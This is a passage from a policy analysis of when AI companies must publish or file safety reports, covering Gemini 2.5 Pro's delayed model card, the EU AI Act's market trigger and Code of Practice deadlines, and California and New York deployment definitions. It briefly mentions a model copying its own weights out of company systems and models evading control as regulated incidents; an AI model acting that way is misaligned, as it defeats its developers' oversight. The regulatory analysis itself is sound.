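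Google's spokespeople don't seem to have used the company's better defence. Google promised to publish a report for each significant release, and it did publish one. No text required it to do so on the same day. Read literally, the White House and G7 commitments allow a 22-day delay and set no clear limit on longer ones.

Most people would take a promise to report on a release as a promise to report at about the time of the release. The White House document supports that reading, since it justifies the reports by what users need to understand. There is a decent case for a month's grace, because a same-day deadline might lead a company to rush its tests or write up only the easy ones. But Google could have asked for that period in 2023, or announced the policy before launching the model. It did neither, and its explanation changed within two weeks.

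PauseAI argued that Google violated the spirit of paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, on assessing risks before deployment, and explicitly violated paragraph VIII. The charge under paragraph I is weaker. Google did test before release, and the text calls for outside results only "as appropriate". It mentions a company's home government, which for Google is the American one, so late access for a British institute isn't clearly a breach. The late access was still a step back, since Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate.

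Google also promised, in Paragraph VIII, to explain whether governments took part in its assessments. It declined to do so when reporters asked in April, and it left the names of its testers out of the updated card. It named them only five months after the release, to a magazine. Paragraph VIII has no deadline either, but Google's refusal to answer a direct question is harder to excuse than publishing late.

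Some critics claimed more than the evidence showed. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Fortune that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market quickly and look into its safety later. Her comparison assumes that Google skipped the tests, but the evidence shows only that it skipped publishing the results. Still, as Transformer had already pointed out, when companies regulate themselves, outsiders can check their work only by reading about it. On 26 March, outsiders could not have told whether Google had tested its model thoroughly or barely at all.

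### Deep research, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

Other companies besides Google also released models without a report in 2025, but they did not cite the release stage as a reason.

In February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that carries out long research tasks online. It published the safety report 22 days later, by TIME's count, the same delay as for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI said that it had done "rigorous safety testing" and gave Transformer some details on request, but this did not explain the delay. The White House promise concerns "model public releases", so OpenAI might have argued that deep research was a new product and not a new model, but neither outlet reports that it did.

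The disagreement over GPT-4.1 was about capability. In April 2025 OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report on the model because it was "not a frontier model". The same week, OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini with a safety report. These models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

The wording of the commitments supported OpenAI more than it did Google. The White House promise covers only models more powerful than any already released, and the Seoul commitments cover only those that match or exceed the most advanced models. A model less capable than others from the same company arguably falls outside both. The G7 code is less clear because it covers "the most advanced AI systems" without defining them.

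OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks below the company's limit for release. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that limit. Because the frontier advances, a model can be more capable than every model that needed a report a year earlier and still need none under a relative test. The fixed threshold of 10^26 operations in the American rules avoids this problem but creates the ones that Governor Newsom complained about.

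xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and seems to have given no reason. TIME wrote at the end of August that the company had still not published one. The magazine may have missed the Grok 4 model card, which is dated 20 August, nine days before the lawmakers' letter and about six weeks after the launch. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, but their promise to report isn't tied to a release event. A critic could therefore complain that xAI had not yet published a report, but couldn't identify a day on which it became overdue.

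| Release in 2025 | When the safety report came | Reason the company gave | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | After 22 days | None for the delay | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | After 22 days, with fuller results after 34 | The release was experimental | Release stage |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | OpenAI said it would not publish one | Not a frontier model | Capability |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | About six weeks, by the date on the card | None reported | None |

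A clearer definition of "release" would have helped only with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For GPT-4.1, the question is which models a rule covers. The public had access to deep research and Grok 4, and the companies don't appear to have disputed that, so those cases lacked a deadline and someone to enforce it.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a model card, but AI safety experts criticised the card's lack of detail. Kahn and Nolan described it as similar in length and detail to Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reporting deadline does not prevent this problem unless the rules also specify what the report must contain.

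### Practice after the dispute

Google now publishes model cards for previews. As of November 2026, Google DeepMind's list gives one date for each card, the day the company published or last updated it. The card for Gemini 3 Pro still has the date the preview opened. Its replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has its own card, dated 19 February 2026.

The card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a finished product, is also dated the day of the model's stable release. This suggests that whether Google publishes a card on launch day no longer depends on the preview label.

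The list also addresses part of Bankston's worry about model families, because it has separate cards for minor versions, such as Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, and for specialised ones, such as the version of Gemini 2.5 that operates a computer. Readers have to check each card to see whether it describes new tests or relies on those of a related model, as the May 2025 card did.

The list is a poor tool for measuring delays because each update erases the previous date. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it shows only 27 June 2025, 94 days after the launch, and omits the dates of the card's three earlier versions. A fair measurement would require archived copies and a decision about whether a six-page card ends the delay or only the version with the test results does.

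In 2025, OpenAI mostly published safety reports on the day of release, as it did for o3 and o4-mini in April. TIME noted in August that GPT-5 and other recent OpenAI launches had same-day reports, with deep research as the exception. Transformer reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published system cards with their new models. The Grok 4 card suggests that xAI could publish weeks after a launch.

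These habits were voluntary in 2025, and a company could drop them without notice. Anthropic argued for a transparency law, noting that the leading laboratories already published frameworks for managing severe risks but could withdraw them as models became more powerful. A legal requirement would prevent that, and Anthropic wanted it to cover system cards too. California has required a report at deployment since January 2026, so a card published on launch day may now reflect a legal duty as much as company policy.

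## 2024 to 2026: the European test of placing a model on the market

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) takes its trigger from EU product law. Most duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market, the same event that brings a toy or a machine under EU safety rules. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and these duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

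A company that places its model on the market becomes the model's "provider". It must write technical documentation for regulators, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so the presumption covers Model M.

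### The parts of the definition

The trigger depends on two definitions in Article 3 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*. A model is "placed on the market" when it is first made available on the EU market. "Making available" means supplying the model there for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A developer can apply the test in five steps.

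1. The model must be general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough criterion: more than 10^23 training operations, and the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video. M exceeds that figure a thousandfold.
2. The developer must supply the model to someone. API access is enough, so the weights never have to leave the developer's servers.
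3. The supply must reach the Union market. An American company is covered if it has European customers.
4. The supply must be part of a commercial activity. The Commission's handbook on product rules, known as the Blue Guide, takes this to mean supplying goods in a business-related context. A free chatbot from a company that sells AI services easily qualifies.
5. It must be the first such supply. Later ones don't restart the process.

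The guidelines treat everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as a single model, before and after release. Pre-training is the long first phase of training, which gives a model its general abilities. M's preview and finished version are therefore the same model, so general availability on day 210 triggers nothing new.

An earlier draft, the *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025), was stricter. It came from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under the draft, if a developer modified its own model using more than about 3 × 10^24 operations, the result could count as a "distinct model" that needed its own risk assessment. The final version dropped this rule, so a developer can heavily retrain an old model and only has to provide updates.

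The date of first supply also determines which models get extra time. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for any model that was on the market before 2 August 2025, and the European Commission extends this to the model's whole life. *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, notes that models placed on the market later had to comply from their first day. A company that opened a preview on 1 August 2025 could gain two years if the preview counted as placing the model on the market. That company would want the preview to count, the opposite of Google's position on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

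### The Commission's examples

The guidelines list nine situations in which a model is on the market. In eight of them, people outside the company get access to the model or to a product that contains it:

- a software library or package
- an API
- a public repository from which people can download the model
- a physical copy
- a cloud computing service
- a copy on a customer's own infrastructure
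- a chatbot on a website
- a mobile app

None of these examples depends on how many people have access, and a copy on one customer's servers counts as placing a model on the market. The list doesn't include previews, betas or pilots.

The ninth example is a model used only for the company's own internal processes. It counts as placed on the market if those processes are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties" or affect the rights of people in the Union. The April draft had no such example, and its ninth item was a model built into the provider's own products, which outsiders would at least use indirectly. The Commission therefore added internal use between April and July 2025.

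The final text also ties every example to the Union or European market, which the draft did not do consistently, as the law firm Orrick pointed out in *EU Commission* (2025). The change matters for limited releases because the developer chooses the customers. If all 40 of M's partners are American and use M only in the United States, the European duties don't begin on day 120. If the developer also blocks Europeans from the preview, the duties don't begin on day 150 either. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview raises the same question of whether a model has been placed on the European market.

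A partner can bring M to Europe without the developer's involvement. If an American partner built M into an accounting program and started selling the program in France on day 135, the European Commission would treat M as placed on the Union market that day, with M's developer as the provider. The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally ruling out distribution and use in the Union. The partner then becomes the provider and has to document a model that it didn't train and may know little about.

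The guidelines aren't binding. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Free previews, closed betas and paid pilots

Because the guidelines don't mention these forms of access, the answers below are inferences from the definitions and examples. They assume that the users are in the Union.

| Form of access | On the market? | Main reason |
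|---|---|---|
| Free public preview | Yes | The price doesn't matter, and the examples include chatbots and apps |
| Paid pilot with one company | Almost certainly | The customer gets the model for its own use, and one customer is enough |
| Closed beta in which invited users do their own work | Probably | This is still a supply for use in a business context |
| Closed beta in which invited users only look for faults | Probably not | It is testing before the model reaches the market |
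| Contractors whom the developer pays to attack the model | Very unlikely | They provide a service to the developer |

The test most clearly covers free previews. Calling Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" would not have exempted it, since anyone could open the model in an app and Google offered it as part of its business. The Act's duties for these models didn't yet apply in March 2025, so Google broke no European rule. They had taken effect by the time Google released the Gemini 3 Pro preview in November 2025. If Google opened that preview to Europeans at launch and had built the model from a new pre-training run, the duties applied from that day, even though Google never made the model generally available.

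A paid pilot is nearly as clear. The definition has no minimum duration, so supplying a model under a short contract that either side can cancel can still count as placing it on the market, even if the company calls it a trial. If even one of the 40 partners uses M for its own work in the Union on day 120, M is on the market.

The closed beta is harder to classify, because the Act gives a developer two ways to argue that it doesn't count as placing the model on the market. One is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development on a model "prior to" its being placed on the market. For a beta this is circular, because the exclusion ends when the model is placed on the market, and that happens once the developer supplies it for use. A developer that invites 200 companies to "test" M by running their customer service on it is arguably both testing M and supplying it for use.

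The developer has a somewhat better argument under the Blue Guide, which lists transfers that don't place a product on the market. One is handing over pre-production units for testing while the product is still in the manufacturing stage. Under the Commission's guidelines, the examples should be interpreted in line with the Blue Guide, so a real test version of a model could qualify for this exclusion. But the exclusion suits a car prototype better than a hosted model, because the prototype differs physically from the cars sold, while a beta model may be identical to the one customers later buy, as the two labels for Gemini 2.5 Pro showed.

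Purpose separates testing access from a limited release, and it is probably the best criterion here too. To determine the purpose, a regulator would have to look at the contracts and at what people actually did with the model, and could learn very little from the programme's name.

### The Cyber Resilience Act's rule for betas

The EU adopted a much clearer rule for ordinary software in the same year as the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, sets security requirements for products with digital elements, and most of these requirements are due to apply from December 2027. Under Article 4, member states may not block unfinished software that doesn't yet comply, provided the manufacturer offers it only for testing, for no longer than testing requires, and visibly marks it as non-compliant.

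A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, lists alpha versions, beta versions and release candidates as examples. It adds that manufacturers should assess the risks first, meet the security requirements as far as they can, and not force users to upgrade to a test version.

The AI Act has nothing comparable for general-purpose models. It has no category for unfinished models, so it doesn't limit how long a beta may last, require a warning to users or list minimum precautions. A developer running a closed beta has either all the duties of a provider or none, depending on how a regulator interprets "supply" and "testing".

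The AI Act does include a testing rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire. The last sentence of Article 2(8) removes "testing in real world conditions" from the general exclusion, and Article 60 regulates it. The authorities must approve the developer's testing plan, and in most cases the participants must consent. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once by the same length. A test that meets the conditions doesn't count as placing the system on the market. In July 2026 the EU extended this procedure to more kinds of products, but not to general-purpose models.

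Copying the Cyber Resilience Act's software rule into the AI Act would help with closed betas, but it might weaken the treatment of public previews. The rule doesn't limit the number of testers, so a company could postpone its duties by inviting hundreds of millions of people to "test" a chatbot. The main protection would be the ban on purposes other than testing. Gemini previews that customers use in production would fail that condition. A free preview in an app would be harder to judge, because it is unclear whether a student who asks it for help with an essay is testing it.

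### Three clocks for Model M

European reporting on a model like M has three deadlines, each counted from a different event. The Act sets the first. The other two come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Meta said that month that it would not sign the Code. Companies that don't sign have to explain to the AI Office how they comply by other means.

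| Report | Starting event | Date for Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Notification to the Commission | The developer knows that training will pass 10^25 operations | Within two weeks, probably before day 0 |
| Model Report to the AI Office | The model is placed on the market | Day 120 if a partner uses M in the Union, otherwise day 150 |
| Full Model Report after a permitted delay | The same, with an interim report first | Day 141 or day 171 |
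| Update after a material change | The change itself | Before the changed version is released |
| Regular update | Six months since the last report | About day 303 or day 333 |

#### The notification

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or of learning that the model will meet it. Companies reserve computing power long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start. If M's developer commits the necessary computers on day −30, the notice is due by day −16. If the developer made no estimate and the run used 10^26 operations at a steady rate over 50 days, M would pass the 10^25 threshold on day 5, and the notice would be due by day 19.

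In the short notice, the developer estimates the number of operations to two significant figures and explains how it reached the estimate, which may be off by up to 30%. Unlike the count in the American proposal of 2024, the total covers more than one training run. It includes fine-tuning and the computing used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer later threw away. Computing used for safety tests does not count.

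A developer can argue in the notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to exempt the model, because it believes they manage the risk without removing it.

This clock doesn't fit neatly with the Act's definitions. A company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before that point. On a strict reading, nobody is yet a provider on day −16. The Commission therefore looks at what the company intends. Its *General FAQ* refers to models "to be placed on the EU market", and the guidelines describe training a model with a view to selling it there. A company that trains M purely for its own use could therefore argue that it owes no notice.

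#### The Model Report

Companies that sign the Code's chapter on safety and security agree to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they place a model on the market. The report describes the model, the risk assessment, the safeguards and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also cover how the developer has used the model so far, including to build or test other models, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

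The Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. The company must still send an interim report straight away, with its reasons for going ahead. Without public holidays, 15 business days is three weeks, which gives M's developer until day 141 if the partner release counts, or day 171 if the preview is the first release that counts.

Google took one day longer than those three weeks to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But with an interim report, the regulator would have known on launch day why Google thought the model was safe enough.

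The public gets much less. Developers send Model Reports to the AI Office through EU SEND, a confidential filing system described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Code asks companies to publish a summary of a Model Report only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it sets no deadline. Someone who opens M's preview in Madrid on day 150 can expect to find a summary of the training content, but European rules don't guarantee a safety report.

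The Model Report has one advantage over the quarterly filings the United States proposed in 2024. It is due at release, so it can include at least a month of findings from M's outside testers.

#### Updates and incidents

A company must update its Model Report if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools and a serious incident. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and the update before releasing the changed version. The company then sends the updated report to the AI Office within five business days.

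If M's finished version differs materially from the preview, the company must have the update ready before day 210 and may send it to the AI Office up to a week later. If nothing material has changed, the company doesn't need to report at general availability. For its most capable models, a company also sends an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed since the last report.

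Incident reports follow a separate timetable, which starts when the company learns of its model's involvement. The Code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The European Commission counts a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems as a reportable breach. That could happen before release, but the Act places the reporting duty on providers, and a company that hasn't yet supplied its model to anyone may argue that it isn't a provider.

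### Whether staff use counts

The developer's staff start using M on day 60. If that places M on the market, the Model Report is due by then, 60 days before any partner has access and 30 days before outside testing begins. Matteo Pistillo's legal commentary *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (current version May 2026) sets out the arguments for and against treating internal use as placing a model on the market.

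Pistillo's main argument for coverage relies on the difference between a model and a system. A system is a model together with the parts that make it usable, such as an interface and access to files. The Act applies to systems when someone puts them into service, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". It applies to models only once they are on the market. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".

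Employees rarely work with a model's weights directly. The company's staff would use M through a chat window or a coding agent, a program that lets the model edit and run code. On Pistillo's reading, that tool is a system that the company puts into service on day 60, so M is on the market from then on.

Pistillo also considers a broader argument that "use on the Union market" in a commercial activity might include a company's use of its own model for its own business. He doubts this, because it would leave little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service, and the lawmakers used both terms. But he adds that excluding internal models would have an odd result. The Act would apply to a company's internal system if it contained a weaker, specialised model, but not if it contained the company's most capable general-purpose model.

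The best case against covering a model that a company keeps to itself begins with the plain meaning of the words, because the company hasn't put the model on any market. In a single sentence, Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting *systems* into service but only placing *models* on the market, so the omission is unlikely to be an accident. The Blue Guide also supports this reading. It generally doesn't treat products that a manufacturer makes for its own use as placed on the market, although some EU laws cover them anyway.

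Recital 97 also supports Pistillo's case less than the sentence he relies on suggests. It later exempts a company's own model from the duties for models when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The drafters evidently meant to leave out some internal use. But the next sentence, which the AI Office quoted in its draft, adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". M is such a model. Supporters of coverage can read this as cancelling the exemption for frontier models, though opponents can reply that an obligation is only "relevant" once something has triggered it.

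Both sides are arguing over a recital, which is a weakness for Pistillo in particular. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but a recital can't override them. He cites case law for both points. Recital 97 therefore couldn't bring internal models within the law's scope if a court thought that Article 2(1)(a) clearly excluded them, though it might well decide the case if the court found the article ambiguous.

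The Commission's ninth example supports a middle position. Pistillo cites it as support for the broad reading, but he quotes only the words "used for internal processes" and leaves off the conditions. With the conditions, the result depends on what M's staff do with it:

- If the company's Dublin office uses M to screen job applicants, M affects the rights of people in the Union and is probably on the market.
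- If engineers use M to maintain a service that Europeans pay for, the question is whether M is "essential". It may not be at first, when people could still do the work without it, but it could become essential as the company comes to depend on it.
- If researchers in California use M to design its successor, the link to a European product is distant, and the company has a good argument that M isn't on the Union market.

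Critics of unreported internal use worry most about the last of these, which the example covers least clearly. Article 2(6) of the Act separately excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo argues that this exclusion wouldn't cover most AI research inside a company, because a model the company also plans to sell has more than one purpose, and recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately.

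He borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, to separate scientific from product-oriented research. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a small model to have a hidden flaw in order to study that flaw would be scientific research. Finding ways to use chips more efficiently in the next training run would be product-oriented.

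Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and EU data protection law doesn't use scale to define research. Purpose can also be hard to separate, since a discovery about how models learn may end up in the next product. But M probably doesn't meet the requirement that research be its "sole" purpose, because the company intends from the start to sell it.

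The system argument is strong enough that a cautious company with European staff should prepare for it, but a court could reject it on a reasonable reading of the text. It is strongest for tools that employees in the Union use to run a commercial service, and weakest for tools used for research outside the Union.

If a model will later be released, the answer affects when the AI Office reads about the risks of staff use, but the developer must consider those risks either way. The European Commission counts the pre-training run as the start of a model's life, and providers have to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout that life. Signatories of the Code also agree to continue developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable. For M, the dispute is therefore over whether the AI Office reads about the risks on day 60 or day 120. The answer matters far more if the company never releases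 the model, because without a trigger the AI Office might never receive a report on it.

### Enforcement and the 2026 amendment

The duties applied for a year before the Commission's powers to enforce them on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce risks or recall the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of early December 2026, no public decision or fine appears to have settled how the market test applies to previews, betas or internal use. The July 2025 guidelines are still the best evidence of the Commission's view.

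The EU amended the Act just before those powers began. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law on 27 July. It postponed most rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, but did not change the 2024 definitions of placing and making available on the market, the exclusions for research and testing, or the notification duty.

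The amendment removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, which would have given the code general validity across the Union. The reasons given were that codes have "limited legal effect" and that following one doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. The 15 business days for a late Model Report therefore remain a term of a voluntary code. The Act contains no such allowance, so a company that takes the extra time is relying on the Commission to honour the arrangement.

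The amendment may also make the question of staff use harder to avoid. The AI Office already supervised systems built by the same company as the general-purpose model inside them. With some exceptions, it now has exclusive authority over these systems, including when the system and the model were built by separate companies in the same group. That authority extends to the company's own use of such a system. The AI Office can enter business premises in the Union, examine records and order a company to explain how its system works. If M's coding agent counts as a system in service, officials could inspect how the Dublin office uses it. However, many of the detailed rules they might enforce there apply only to high-risk uses such as hiring, and not before December 2027.

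## 2025 and 2026: American state laws and the meaning of "deploy"

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires a developer to publish a transparency report, the law's main public report, by the time it "deploys" a frontier model. The law defines "deploy" as giving a "third party" access to the model, which avoids much of Europe's argument over staff use. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect at the start of 2026. New York has since copied California's definition of "deploy", and Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026.

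### The definition in SB 53

The act defines "deploy" in two sentences, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. They set two conditions and an exception:

- The developer must "make a frontier model available to a third party".
- The access must be for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software".
- Access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count.

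The conditions are easy to meet. A customer who only sends questions to a hosted model is using it, and someone who downloads the weights is copying it. The act doesn't require a price or a minimum number of users. It doesn't mention previews or betas, so a developer can't postpone the report just by calling a release one of these. The definition also has no geographical condition like the European one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's comparison of the two states, points out that SB 53 isn't expressly limited to developers based in California and may apply beyond the state.

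The act doesn't define "third party". Employees presumably aren't third parties, so ordinary staff use doesn't count as deployment. The status of other companies in the same group is less clear. SB 53 defines "affiliate", but uses the term to add up a group's revenue and doesn't specify whether an affiliate is a third party. If M's developer belonged to a conglomerate, it could argue that opening the model to all employees of its sister companies was still internal use.

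The threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations, but California counts them differently from the 2024 federal proposal. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into several runs. Outsiders may still struggle to tell which models the law covers, because only the developers know the real figures. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above the threshold, based on estimates: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5.

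The testing exception is harder to apply. The purpose that matters seems to be the developer's, since the text exempts "making" a model available for testing, not using it for testing. What users do with the model is then evidence of why the developer gave them access. "Primary" is looser than SB 1047's "exclusively", so access may still count as testing if a tester gets some paid work done with the model. Likewise, releasing a product doesn't count as testing just because the developer reads users' complaints.

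SB 53 doesn't explain how to rank multiple purposes for giving access to a model. One workable test is whether the developer would still have given access if it had expected to learn nothing about the model. It would still sell access to a paying customer, but it would have no reason to hire a red team.

The exception also covers only work on the model itself. A security firm that uses M to look for holes in a bank's network is evaluating the bank, not M. Using a free chatbot's conversations to help train M's successor isn't developing M, at least on a literal reading.

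### Five kinds of access

The table applies the definition to five common arrangements. No court appears to have ruled on any of them, so the answers are interpretations of the text.

| Access | Does it count as deployment? | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor attacks the model for the developer | No | The text |
| Customers pay to use the model through an API | Yes | The text |
| Anyone can use a preview that collects feedback | Almost certainly | "Primary purpose" |
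| Invited companies use a closed beta | It depends on the programme | "Primary purpose" |
| Visitors to a public comparison site try the model without knowing its name | Probably not | "Primary purpose" |

A contractor's red-team access is exempt whether or not the contractor is a third party. A contractor that works under the developer's direction may not be one. If it is, the access is still exempt because its purpose is to evaluate the model. The access stops being exempt only if the contractor also gets the model for its own business, for example in exchange for a lower fee.

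An API-only product, by contrast, clearly counts as deployed once it has its first paying customer, because customers can use the model and combine it with their own software, and the definition includes both.

A public preview also meets the two conditions. The developer's only defense is to argue that it opened the preview mainly to improve the model. Google gave roughly that account of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, before the law existed. A court would probably reject that argument for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because any product with a feedback button could then be exempt. The law doesn't explicitly say that a public preview counts as deployment, though, so the answer still depends on a judgement about the developer's purpose.

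As in Europe, the treatment of a closed beta depends on the programme's terms. Suppose M's developer invites 200 companies. If the contract requires them to file test reports, bars them from using M in live products and ends when testing ends, the exception probably applies. If the companies run their customer service on M and the developer only asks for comments, it probably doesn't. Many betas will fall between these cases. A developer that classes a borderline beta as testing publishes no report, so outsiders have no document they can use to question that decision.

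The strangest case is the comparison site, where any visitor can type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Suppose M's developer supplies the model under a code name before launch to see how it ranks. The site's operator and visitors are all third parties, and a visitor may well paste in a real work problem and use the answer. But the developer is taking part to measure the model, and would have little reason to do so if it got no votes back. The exception therefore probably applies. It has no limit on numbers or duration, so this is probably true even if a million people take part.

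One argument against treating this as evaluation is that the developer may mainly want a high ranking for its advertising, which is closer to marketing. Another is that if the site lets visitors choose the model and talk to it for as long as they like, it offers something very like a free chatbot. Still, this is the widest gap in the exception, because strangers could ask M for dangerous help before any report on its safeguards was public. A report wouldn't help the visitors much, though, unless the site revealed which model they were talking to.

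### What the developer must publish

SB 53 requires the report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so it does not allow a delay like the 22 days Google took to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The duty, whose text appears in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, has two levels.

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts, none of which requires a safety test: its website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

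A large frontier developer is one whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its safety framework. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evading control.

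A system card can contain all of this. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the full text for five years. The item on outside evaluators partly covers what British lawmakers wanted from Google in 2025, although California requires developers to disclose the extent of the evaluators' involvement, not their names.

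Under SB 53, the developer must publish the report but does not need the state to approve it before opening access. The law also sets no level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. It regulates the report's timing much more strictly than its depth, because the developer's own framework sets out which assessments the report will summarise.

The requirement to publish a framework doesn't depend on deployment. It applies to large frontier developers, and a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. If M were its developer's first such model, the developer could need a framework from day 0. The framework would describe the company's general approach and wouldn't have to mention M.

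### Changed versions and Model M

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a new report when it deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law doesn't define that phrase, but a large developer's framework must describe how the company decides that a model has changed enough to require a new report.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy both California law and the European Code of Practice, gives no criterion for when a model is "substantially modified" under the California act, although the act requires a description of this. The framework does describe when OpenAI would update a report for models under the EU's AI Act, for instance after further training that materially changes a model's capabilities. It also mentions lighter tests that may follow the release of an updated model and help decide whether a report needs updating.

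The wording limits the repeat duty in two ways. First, the developer has to deploy the changed version. M's developer could retrain the model every week for its own staff without needing a new report. Second, the model itself has to change, and opening it to more users doesn't change it. Suppose the developer gives M to 40 vetted companies, with a report that describes the risks of their using it. Thirty days later it opens the same model to everyone. The risks may be quite different, because anyone can now look for ways around the safeguards, but the act doesn't clearly require a second report. A careful company would write the first report with the public launch in mind, or update it voluntarily.

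Applying the definition to Model M gives the following dates. We assume that the developer had revenue above $500 million.

- Staff use on day 60 isn't deployment, because no third party has access.
- Outside testing on day 90 falls under the exception.
- Partner access on day 120 is deployment, because the 40 firms use M for their own work. The transparency report is due by then.
- The public preview on day 150 and general availability on day 210 require a new report only if that version of M is substantially modified.

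If the partners' main task were to find faults in M, the report could wait until day 150. So the description of the partner programme can move the due date by 30 days. The main European report on M could be due the same day, but the developer would send that one to the AI Office and publish the California report on its own website. SB 53 also partly covers staff use, since large developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from that use.

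### New York's change of definition

New York began with a much earlier trigger. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the legislature in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. The version introduced in the Assembly that year defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make one foreseeably available to third parties. That text, which the New York State Senate publishes, did not limit "use" to outsiders, so a developer's own use counted.

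The bill's testing exception also differed from California's in that it depended on need rather than motive. It covered access or use that was "reasonably necessary" for training or developing the model, for evaluating it or other frontier models, or for complying with the law. M's developer could show that some outside testing was necessary. It would have found it harder to show that a beta needed 200 companies when 20 would do, or that an evaluation required a website open to anyone. The exception for "developing" applied only to the model in question, so using M to write code for its successor would probably have counted as deployment.

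Under that wording, M's developer would have needed a written safety protocol before day 60, along with a redacted copy for the public and the Attorney General and safeguards against unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. The developer would also have had to record its tests, as and when reasonably possible, in enough detail for others to repeat them. Unlike SB 53, the bill forbade deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company training its first model of this size would have had to publish a shorter protocol before training began.

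Legislators changed parts of the bill before it became law, and in 2026 they replaced the 2025 article with a new one. The Assembly's text of the amendment, published by the New York State Senate, uses California's definition of "deploy" word for word, including "primary purpose", and imposes the same duty to publish a transparency report.

| Law or bill | Does the developer's own use count? | Testing exception | First deployment of Model M |
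|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | Purposes "exclusively" related to training, evaluation or legal compliance | Day 60 |
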